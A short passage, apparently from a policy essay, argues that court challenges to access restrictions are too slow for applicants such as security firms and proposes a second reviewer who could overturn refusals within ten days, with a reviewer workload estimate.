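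The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and guarantee that companies can challenge restrictions in court. Courts could deter abuse, but they are too slow for most applicants. If a security firm wins after a year and the head start lasted six months, its competitors have already used it. A second reviewer who could overturn a refusal within ten days would help far more applicants. At 15 hours per case, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could hear ten appeals a week and still complete 30 first reviews.
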